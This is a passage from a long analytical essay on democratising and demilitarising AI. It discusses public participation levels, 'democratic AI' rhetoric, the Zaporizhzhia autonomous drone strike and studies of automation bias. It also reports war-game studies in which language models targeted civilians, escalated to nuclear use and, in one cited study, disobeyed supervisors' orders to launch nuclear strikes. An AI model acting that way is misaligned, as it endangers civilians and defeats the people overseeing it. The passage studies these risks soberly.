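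| L4 | Starts automatically | The company has promised in advance to call a binding panel whenever a defence ministry asks for a new use. |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies that check one another also decide when to call panels and how to run them. |

Executives lose their veto at L3. L4 matters almost as much, because a company that chooses when to consult people can avoid consulting them on awkward questions.

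Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI exercise shows that public participation can transfer very little power. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI model to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, altered the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the clauses to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues classify this as a move from L0 to L1. The participants influenced a model's principles, but Anthropic set the question, edited the answers and decided how much to use. The participants could not stop a release or refuse a customer. The exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed its criteria for accepting principles in advance, and L3 with a binding promise to adopt the result.

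*Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* criticises many advocates for treating democratic governance as a cure-all "without clear mechanisms or authority". Anthropic's exercise had a clear mechanism but very little authority.

A high level does not guarantee a representative process. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at L4 for that work, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but only inform the company's decisions, so they remain at L1. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately from its level, asking whether its members are representative and well informed, whether outsiders can manipulate it, whether the company can legally bind itself and whether the public accepts the result. Quality matters because binding a company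 to a badly run panel could be worse than leaving its executives in charge.

They also consider the objection that public processes would slow democracies down and help their rivals. They reply that good processes need not be slow, and that the rivalry is supposed to protect democratic values. This only partly addresses the security concern, since a government that expects an attack next week cannot wait for a panel to meet. But a panel could settle many of the rules before an emergency, including who may suspend them and for how long.

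### "Democratic AI" as a slogan of rivalry

In July 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave "democratic AI" a geopolitical meaning. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, reported on an article in which Altman argued that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI and open access to its benefits, or authoritarian powers would use it to strengthen and extend their rule. Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war* quotes Altman's warning that American leadership is "far from guaranteed". It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in October 2024 that democracies should have "the upper hand" when powerful AI arrives.

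This argument is serious, because a citizens' assembly would be of little use in a country that a better-armed neighbour could coerce. But "democratic" here describes the states in the lead and leaves open who decides what those states and their companies do. A model that a democratic government built in secret for its army would count as democratic, even though citizens could neither use it nor vote on it. The slogan also works against demilitarisation, because a country that must stay ahead of armed rivals has a reason to put AI into its own forces sooner. Freethink objects to treating AI as a national project in this way and suggests that countries pool their talent and resources, as European states did for physics research at CERN.

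OpenAI offered a fuller definition in May 2025, when it launched its OpenAI for Countries programme. Its examples of democratic principles were people's freedom to choose how they use and direct AI, limits on governments using AI to amass control, and a free market. These would protect important liberties, but none gives the public a say in what OpenAI builds. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world* found the plan to be mostly rhetoric, with few details. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, yet OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the programme as "rooted in democratic values".

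The Emirati deal is easier to defend as diffusion among states, meaning the spread of AI from the countries that have most of it to those that have little. Most AI compute is in the United States, so other governments can reasonably ask for a larger share. But one of OpenAI's principles for the programme is to keep the most advanced infrastructure in America, so its partners would gain capacity without catching up.

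Diffusion among states is also a poor guide to how AI affects the people in them. A government that obtains a powerful model could offer it to every school or use it to watch every citizen, and either would narrow the gap with the United States. Which states receive the model matters more to a defence planner. Sharing AI with allies can strengthen an alliance, but sharing it with every state would also give it to the rivals that the alliance exists to deter.

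### Superintelligence for everyone or under a government

The difference between spreading AI and governing it is starker with superintelligence. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) uses "democratizing" to mean that many people have access to superintelligent AI. Dickens contrasts this with a single dominant AI that a democratic government controls, or that does whatever the public votes for.

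Dickens prefers wide access because he wants to protect civil liberties. Today no individual is overwhelmingly stronger than the next most powerful people, and that balance restrains would-be dictators. If a few people controlled a superintelligence, everyone else would keep their rights only as long as those few allowed. Controlling it by vote would not remove the danger, because a majority could use the AI to force its way of life on everyone. He calls this "homogenizing democracy", a phrase from Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* for a society that organises itself around the majority's values and pushes minorities to go along.

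The contrast is a little too sharp, because democracies can limit what majorities do. Ovadya and colleagues note that the idea of democracy often includes human rights, the rule of law and institutional checks. A constitutional government could control a superintelligence and still lack the legal power to impose a religion. But Dickens's worry would remain, because a constitution restrains a government only while someone else can enforce it.

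He sketches a gradual way to keep power balanced. A developer first gives everyone a personal assistant that is clever but not superintelligent. It then builds a slightly better model that is still too weak to defeat all the older models combined, gives it to everyone, and repeats the process. A developer that kept a new model for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world, which it would lose.

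Dickens gives this approach perhaps a 1–10% chance of getting round a developer's refusal to share. It would also require a binding international agreement, chip monitoring and a way to shut down any violator's data centres. He would rather use such an agreement to pause development altogether.

Even those odds may be generous, because having equally capable models does not give people equal power. A few companies own most of the world's AI compute. Any one of them could run vast numbers of copies for every one that a household ran, and could act at once while millions of households were still trying to organise.

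Dickens thinks two problems have been neglected. One is that personal AI protects only those who have it. Factory-farmed chickens won't have superintelligent assistants, and conscious digital minds, if they ever exist, might have nobody to assert their rights either. This is a real problem, but it isn't a reason to prefer government control, since animals cannot vote and elected governments have mostly failed to protect them too.

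The other problem is competition among many superintelligences with different goals. They might go to war, take revenge or threaten to torture others to get their way, and some might carry out the threat. This counts in favour of fewer systems under firmer control. So does the more familiar danger, which Dickens also mentions, that attack may prove easier than defence. If so, a single malicious owner could do catastrophic damage, however well everyone else behaved.

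### Whether more participation is more democratic

Many proposals for public governance assume that a decision becomes more democratic as more people take part in it. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, rejects the demand for broader and deeper participation in decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that such participation is not needed for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions and uses resources in ways that cause injustice. He also argues that it creates moral blind spots of its own and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate the demand.

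*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) sets out and answers several of these points. On legitimacy, Himmelreich holds that AI has no pervasive impact by itself, because it always works within an institution that already has the relevant power. A benefits office, for instance, has power over claimants with or without software. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social networks and search engines could not have their influence without their algorithms.

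On duplication, they argue that laws leave too much undecided. A parliament that required watermarks on AI-generated text would not, by doing so, have agreed that companies may replace their translators with AI.

The objection about resources is harder to dismiss, because the people AI harms most tend to lack the time, money and connections to take part. Wider participation can therefore give more influence to people who already have it. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants and ask them to help govern AI more than design it, since governing takes less work. They accept that some people, such as those too ill to work, will still need others to represent them.

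Himmelreich also doubts that participation would remedy injustices such as discriminatory hiring software. Wielinga and Buijsman think participation probably would help if the affected groups had real influence. But their main argument does not depend on better results. They hold that people live under domination when an AI system shapes their lives and they have no control over it in return.

Wielinga and Buijsman cite a 2019 experiment with an algorithm that divided goods among members of a group. People did not think the algorithm fairer when it was explained to them, but they did when they could discuss and change the division, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may have valued having a say, or may have discovered that the original division was the best available. The result is also uncomfortable, because a company might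 be able to make people feel fairly treated without giving up any power.

In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they allow that democratisation may have drawbacks.

Himmelreich is right that the number of people who take part is a poor measure of how democratic a decision is. Suppose a company asks the public online whether it should sell its model to armies, and 200,000 people reply, most of them urged to by a campaign group or an arms manufacturer. A parliamentary committee of 15 could make a more democratic decision, because voters can remove its members. So could 150 paid citizens chosen by lottery, who might resemble the population far better than the people who replied online. His objection about duplication is strong where an elected body actually makes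 the decision, but much weaker where a company decides alone or where the people affected live abroad and cannot vote.

His own proposal is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. That could suit military AI, because a parliamentary committee with security clearance can examine secret contracts that a citizens' panel would never see. But the secrecy would also make it hard for voters to know whether the committee was doing its job.

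## The case for restricting military AI, and the replies

Before setting limits on military AI, a parliament or citizens' panel has to judge the five main arguments that campaigners and researchers make for them. The first three are that machines should not decide to kill, that nobody is accountable for a machine's errors, and that models are unreliable but people trust them too much. The other two are that the speed of military AI makes wars escalate, and that military adoption spreads dangerous tools and harms open research. These arguments vary considerably in strength, and each, if sound, would justify a different kind of demilitarisation.

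### Machines should not decide to kill

The moral argument is that deliberately killing a person is permissible only if someone who understands what a death means has judged it justified, and that a machine, however accurate, has no such understanding. It follows that no machine should make the decision. Pope Leo XIV takes this position in his encyclical, and *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) quotes his warning that AI in war risks "reducing victims to data".

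Better technology would not answer this argument, because it is about who decides, regardless of their accuracy. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 5 of every 100 attacks, and a machine does so in 1. Requiring human decisions would then lead to 40 more wrongful attacks in every 1,000. Anyone who holds the argument strictly has to accept these additional attacks, while its opponents have to explain why it would be acceptable for software to choose whom to kill if its error rate were low enough.

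The best reply is that soldiers already kill people whom nobody has judged individually. A gun crew fires at a square on a map, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. If artillery is permissible, the first premise is too strong. Supporters can answer that the gun crew at least decides to fire at that place and time, and that most countries have banned anti-personnel mines.

The argument holds in a narrow form, which requires a person to decide on each attack aimed at people. This would justify a ban on autonomous attacks on people, but it gives no reason to stop a ship's gun from shooting down a missile or an analyst from using a model to translate documents.

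### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had chosen its final target by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) cites Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), who called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

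Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the newspaper's evidence from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside the drones. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so they could see terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of target the system had learned to recognise.

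The missing antennas and the radio silence make remote control by radio very unlikely, but they do not prove that software chose the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would be silent too. The code is therefore the most important evidence, and the public has only the account of it from Ukraine, a party to the war. The newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, but its reporters did photograph the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Nvidia does not sell the part in Russia, but it is available through resale (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

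If the account is right, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station and software trained to recognise propane tanks picked the final target, so a person and a machine shared the decision. According to The Insider, the drone then failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of the tanks. Much of the blame belongs to whoever sent a bomb to a petrol station in a city, because that would have endangered civilians however the bomb was guided.

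The drone would count as an autonomous weapon, but its intended target was a tank. A treaty that banned only autonomous attacks on people might not cover the strike, although three people died. To prevent such strikes, the treaty would also have to restrict autonomous attacks on objects in places where civilians are likely to be.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, appealed to governments in August 2026. In October 2023 they had already jointly asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and to limit when, where and against what targets armies could use the rest. They wanted a binding treaty by 2026.

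### Nobody answers for a machine's error

After a wrongful strike, investigators look for someone who controlled the weapon and could have foreseen what it would do. With an autonomous weapon, there may be no such person. The operator of the Zaporizhzhia drone did not pick the tank, the programmer did not pick the petrol station, and nobody can punish software. If armies should use force only when someone can be held responsible for the result, they should not use weapons that make this impossible.

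Military AI can make it unclear who is responsible for a decision, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, traces the term to a 2004 paper by Matthias and explains that it can also apply to decision support. When a model proposes a target, an analyst forwards it and an officer approves it, the analyst and the officer can each say that the real decision was made elsewhere.

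The accountability gap is often smaller than it looks. An officer who releases a badly tested drone over a city has been reckless, and courts can punish recklessness. States are also responsible under international law for what their forces do, whatever weapon they use. Early reports suggested that users of Israel's Lavender targeting system had only seconds to review each target. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think this was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, investigators know to question those commanders.

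Politics can be a bigger obstacle to prosecution than technology is. No Russian court is likely to try anyone for the Zaporizhzhia strike, but the same is true of Russian strikes with ordinary missiles.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a well-tested system fails in a way nobody could have predicted. Punishing the officer who used it would be scapegoating, but otherwise the victims' families would have nobody to blame. Armies already face this problem when a missile's guidance fails, and they could at least compensate the families and ground the system. On balance, the argument supports rules of responsible use that require detailed records and a named officer for each system. It would justify keeping AI out of targeting only where nobody could reconstruct how the software had influenced a decision.

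### Unreliable models and people who trust them

The practical argument is that armies should not depend on AI where mistakes kill people, because AI systems fail in conditions unlike those they were trained and tested in, and the people who supervise them do not reliably catch the failures.

The evidence for the first premise is good. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as brittleness, a rapid loss of performance in unfamiliar settings. A targeting model trained in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. Testing does not fully solve this, because engineers who repeatedly adjust a system during trials in Europe may make it perform worse in East Asia. War also involves many conditions that nobody could rehearse, and an enemy will try to create more.

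Drinkall tested how general-purpose models choose targets by running 90 simulated crises in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acting for the countries involved over several turns. All three chose civilian objects as targets, which breaks the principle of distinction, the legal rule that attackers must tell military targets from civilian ones. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also became more tolerant of civilian casualties as a crisis went on, with the average score for simulated harm rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

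These were ordinary commercial models, now well out of date, and an army would adapt and test a model before using it. Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept. Even so, the nearly fourfold difference between Llama and Gemini means that a procurement office could change the legal risk of an operation just by changing supplier.

On the second premise, researchers distinguish automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine's advice, from algorithm aversion, which is rejecting that advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and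 could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Across all kinds of advice, the cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the civilians. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, but whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference to them. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

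Skill may explain part of the difference, since people who are good at a task have less reason to take advice. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. And a cadet looking at ten drawings for bonus marks is in a very different position from a tired officer with hundreds of real targets to approve.

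Defenders of military AI reply that people also make terrible mistakes by ignoring machines. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A fair test would compare officers who have AI with officers who don't, and neither experiment did this.

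That reply is sound, but better accuracy would not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People presumably stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Total errors could still fall because the machine would make fewer mistakes, but the person checking would be more likely to miss those that remained.

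If the argument succeeds, it justifies keeping AI out of weapons and targeting, including decision support, until armies can show that a particular system and its users perform better than people alone. This would be a moratorium rather than a permanent ban, because reliability can improve. The argument gives no reason to ban AI from tasks such as scheduling lorry repairs.

### Speed and escalation

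In a crisis, leaders need time to work out what a rival intends. AI shortens the time between detecting a threat and responding, and if both sides use it, each has a reason to respond before the other does. A false alarm could then start a war before anyone could correct it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an armed system on a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

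Armies are getting faster. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to give senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Faster targeting does not necessarily lead to escalation, because a commander could use the time saved to think. The risk of escalation is greatest when a rule or a rival's speed forces an immediate response.

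Most experiments test a related claim, that language models tend to choose escalation. The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), had five models play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five escalated to some degree at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common, and violent or nuclear ones were rare. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues, in which some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

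*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported more alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

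Tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on or near a battlefield, appeared in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a built-in accident rule turned a smaller escalation by GPT-5.2 into one.

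*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI asked eight models to advise a state in 151 expert-written scenarios, half of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to every model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Threats were more common. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

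The two studies' figures differ partly because Payne's 95% is a share of whole games, while the 2% is a share of single answers. A small risk per decision can add up to a large one over a crisis. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, and two players made 16 decisions each, roughly the average in Payne's games, nuclear weapons would be used in nearly half of the games.

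The rest of the gap is probably due to differences in how the studies were designed. Payne's models played to win against an opponent, often with a deadline, and were sometimes told that the opportunity might not come again. The models in the other study answered one question at a time, and "no escalation" was always one of the options.

Jensen and colleagues also found that models gave inconsistent advice, which is a problem even if they are restrained on average. A model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of escalation prompts. In 24%, it chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others, so an officer who asked the same question twice could get opposite advice on whether to threaten nuclear war. Models also chose nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (10%), although the researchers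 point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

### Whether better instructions solve the problem

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They repeated a version of Rivera's war game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model they expected to escalate readily because it had little safety training. They then made two changes that any user could make and ran each version ten times.

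The first change was to lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. This cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. The second was to ask the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, which cut the score to 2.76, 57% below the original 6.37. Nuclear actions, already rare, disappeared. Some escalation remained in every version, and by the last day the average score was 6.5 with the new prompt and 11.1 without it.

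This is a good reply to anyone who thinks language models are inherently warlike, but it is less reassuring about armies. If 50 words can make a model more peaceful, another 50 could make it more aggressive, and a staff officer who wants a strong response will write the prompt accordingly. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. A model that always gave way would score very well on their scale but be useless for deterrence. Their result also comes from one small model, and Payne found that a deadline could undo the restraint of a much stronger one.

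### What a war game cannot show

None of these simulations can show how likely AI is to start a war. Payne describes his own scenarios as deliberately artificial, with fictional states and victory conditions from game theory, and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use. A model would more realistically advise a human decision-maker, but these games include no such person to reject the advice, ask for more options or telephone the other side.

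Limiting models to a fixed list of options can also distort their answers. Jensen and colleagues re-ran a sample of their prompts with an added option to reject the list. Models chose that option in 19% of answers on escalation and 39% on other subjects, usually to combine options or attach conditions. On arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the list proposed conditional cooperation.

It is also hard to say whether the models are worse than people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but it used older models. Human players also know that a war game is a game. Payne suggests that his models may have learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable,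 in which case the results partly reflect the text the models were trained on.

A better experiment would give some teams of officers an AI adviser, leave others without one, and compare their decisions. It still would not reproduce the fear of a real crisis, but it would test the way armies use AI.

War games are much better at revealing faults than at proving safety. Inconsistent answers to identical questions are a fault in any adviser, and a model that behaves differently under a deadline is a poor adviser in a crisis. These faults are enough to justify banning AI from two specific functions, nuclear launch decisions and automatic retaliation, but not to justify banning all military AI. They may also justify keeping general-purpose models out of advice on whether to escalate, at least until someone has tested them with the people who would use them.

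### Dangerous tools and closed research

The last argument for limiting military adoption of AI is that it causes harm outside the armed forces. AI is dual-use, so civilian progress quickly helps armies, and vice versa. As armies come to depend on AI, companies produce more systems that criminals and small militias could copy, and governments gain a reason to keep civilian research secret.

Plenty of evidence shows that the technology moves easily from civilian to military use. Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama, a planning tool for the US military. The Nvidia module in the Molniya drones is a civilian robotics part that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told the New York Times that it cannot track each device after sale. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile.

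But these examples also weaken the argument. The Russian designers used a part that a company had made for robotics, so keeping AI out of armies would not have kept that part off the market. Military adoption may still spread the knowledge of how to turn cheap parts into working weapons, which soldiers on both sides are acquiring quickly.

The harm to research is more speculative. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that governments will restrict publication and travel by AI researchers and impose military secrecy rules on university laboratories. They note that AI hardware is already subject to export controls and expect similar controls on software. They also think uncertainty feeds the arms race, since a government that does not know how useful AI weapons will be may spend heavily to avoid falling behind. Their argument is plausible, but they do not measure how much research has been lost.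 Military money has also paid for open research, including the network that became the internet.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want regulation that AI researchers help to write, not a ban on military AI. If the argument fully succeeded, it would support civilian control of development, because a civilian body could protect open publication. The point about arms races would support ending development driven by military rivalry.

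### The case for military AI

Defenders of military AI make four arguments. AI can make attacks more precise, so fewer civilians die. It can stop attacks that come too fast for people to counter. It can do dangerous work in place of soldiers. And states that want to protect their people have a duty not to leave the technology to aggressors.

Precision would be the best reason to adopt AI if armies could demonstrate it. But the most striking figure for the Maven Smart System is about staffing. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That is a huge gain in efficiency, but it doesn't show how many civilians died. Greater efficiency could even increase civilian deaths. If AI halved the civilian deaths per strike and an army then carried out three times as many strikes,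 deaths would rise by half. This is a real possibility, because US forces hit thousands of targets in Iran in a short time, with AI decision support playing a key part. Armies that believe their systems are more precise should publish civilian casualties per strike, with and without AI.

The argument from defence is stronger. A missile travelling at one kilometre a second covers 20 kilometres in 20 seconds, which is barely enough time for one officer to make a decision and too little for a group. Drones that arrive in waves create a similar problem, and both the United States and Russia have developed specialised systems for shooting them down. An automatic defence against missiles and drones kills nobody if it works properly, so the moral argument does not apply to it, and a ban on autonomous attacks on people could easily exempt it. The exemption would need care, however, because an airliner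 on radar can be mistaken for an attacking aircraft, as happened in the Vincennes case.

Using machines to spare soldiers is clearly worthwhile for some tasks. The Estonian THeMIS, an uncrewed ground vehicle, has been used in Ukraine, and a commander who can send one down a mined road would be wrong to send a driver. Using machines to attack raises two objections. The Pope warns that AI lowers "the threshold for resorting to violence", and a government that expects to lose few soldiers may go to war more readily. Replacing soldiers also removes people who could refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, and a machine cannot be relied on to refuse. But the objection that fewer losses make war more likely also applies to body armour and long-range missiles, and few people would deny soldiers protection in order to make war less attractive.

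Albert makes the fourth argument in reply to the Pope. He is a Catholic who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University, and he writes that the encyclical brought his faith and his profession into conflict. He accepts its premise that war violates human dignity but disagrees that just war theory is outdated. He argues that democratic societies must be prepared to use AI responsibly in war to protect that dignity. He would therefore continue developing military AI, but with "much better, stronger guardrails".

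His conclusion follows if aggressors will use AI whatever democracies do, and if the countries they attack would be much weaker without it. Both premises are reasonable in Ukraine's case. They are strong reasons to reject a complete ban on military AI, especially one that only law-abiding states would observe, but much weaker reasons to reject narrow limits. A state could use AI in its air defences, logistics and intelligence and still require a person to approve every attack on people. The duty to protect also doesn't justify using a system that doesn't work, because an unreliable targeting model endangers the defender's own civilians and troops.

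The difficult case is a weapon that is both effective and objectionable. Radio jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that chooses its own target does not need that link. A country that gave up such drones while its invader kept them could lose soldiers and territory, and governments are reluctant to give them up first because they fear rivals will cheat. According to Meduza, Ukraine is already testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-annexed Crimea.

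## What states say national security requires of AI

Ukraine is testing such weapons because Russia invaded it. Governments at peace have other reasons for wanting advanced AI, which officials tend to group under national security. These reasons amount to four requirements. A state wants to use AI in its own defence, deny it to rivals, stop spies from stealing model weights and research, and have enough chips, data centres and skilled people at home that no foreign government can cut off its access to AI.

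Demilitarisation conflicts mainly with using AI in defence. Wide access conflicts mainly with denying AI to rivals and guarding it from thieves.

### Using AI in defence

Security agencies want AI for intelligence, cyber defence, command and weapons. It can read more intercepted messages than a team of analysts can, find software flaws before an attacker does, combine reports from many units into proposed orders, and steer drones that have lost contact with their pilots. The benefit depends on what rivals can do, since an army that takes an hour to find a target is in trouble mainly if its enemy takes a minute.

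The current US defence AI strategy is a memo of 9 January 2026 from Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. The Department of War (2026) gave it the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* lists three pillars: warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations" (mostly office work). Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are supposed to deliver results quickly. They include AI-powered swarms, software agents that help to manage battles, and GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to generative models. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for the department's programme managers, adds that the memo's "AI Model Parity" requirement is meant to get new models to military users within 30 days of their public release.

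President Trump issued another memo in June. *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he wanted the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026) adds that companies may not alter a model in military use without prior approval, which bears on the dispute over "all lawful purposes" contracts. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials set deadlines for it two months after Hegseth proposed it.

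China's counterpart to the American memo is spread over several broader documents. The State Council's 2017 AI plan calls for using AI in command decisions, war-gaming and military equipment, and for closer ties between civilian and military developers. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government predicted "intelligent warfare", and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress to speed up work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. These documents are older and vaguer than the memo, so they are better evidence of the leaders' aims than of the army's capabilities.

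Britain's Ministry of Defence said in its 2022 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy that it aims to be the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation "for our size". The accompanying policy opposes AI weapons that operate without meaningful, context-appropriate human involvement. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review set a 2027 target for a "digital targeting web" linking sensors, commanders and weapons. The British government evidently thinks it needs AI in targeting but can accept some limits on autonomy.

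### Denying AI to rivals

Governments find it easier to withhold chips than ideas, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. The United States has progressively tightened its export controls on advanced chips since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them.

Until November 2026, the export controls had a loophole that let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since 2023 suppliers have needed a licence to send these chips to a company headquartered in China, even at a site abroad. But a Malaysian firm could buy the chips, install them in its own data centre and rent out computing time. A laboratory in Beijing could then train a model there over the internet and download the weights.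 Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that providing cloud computing power had not counted as an export for nearly twenty years.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute counts as "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would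 reach the threshold, far fewer than developers need to train a leading model.

An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work among several buildings, because linked data centres count together. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk of diversion. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports two exemptions. US-headquartered companies can still receive chips in those five countries if the exporter's monthly reports are in order, and the remote-access rule does not cover recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

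Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that it "sets everyone back in China" (Chan, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that overseas data centres could account for about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027 (cited in Chan, 2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all overseas compute. A six-month delay would nearly double China's average lag of seven months.

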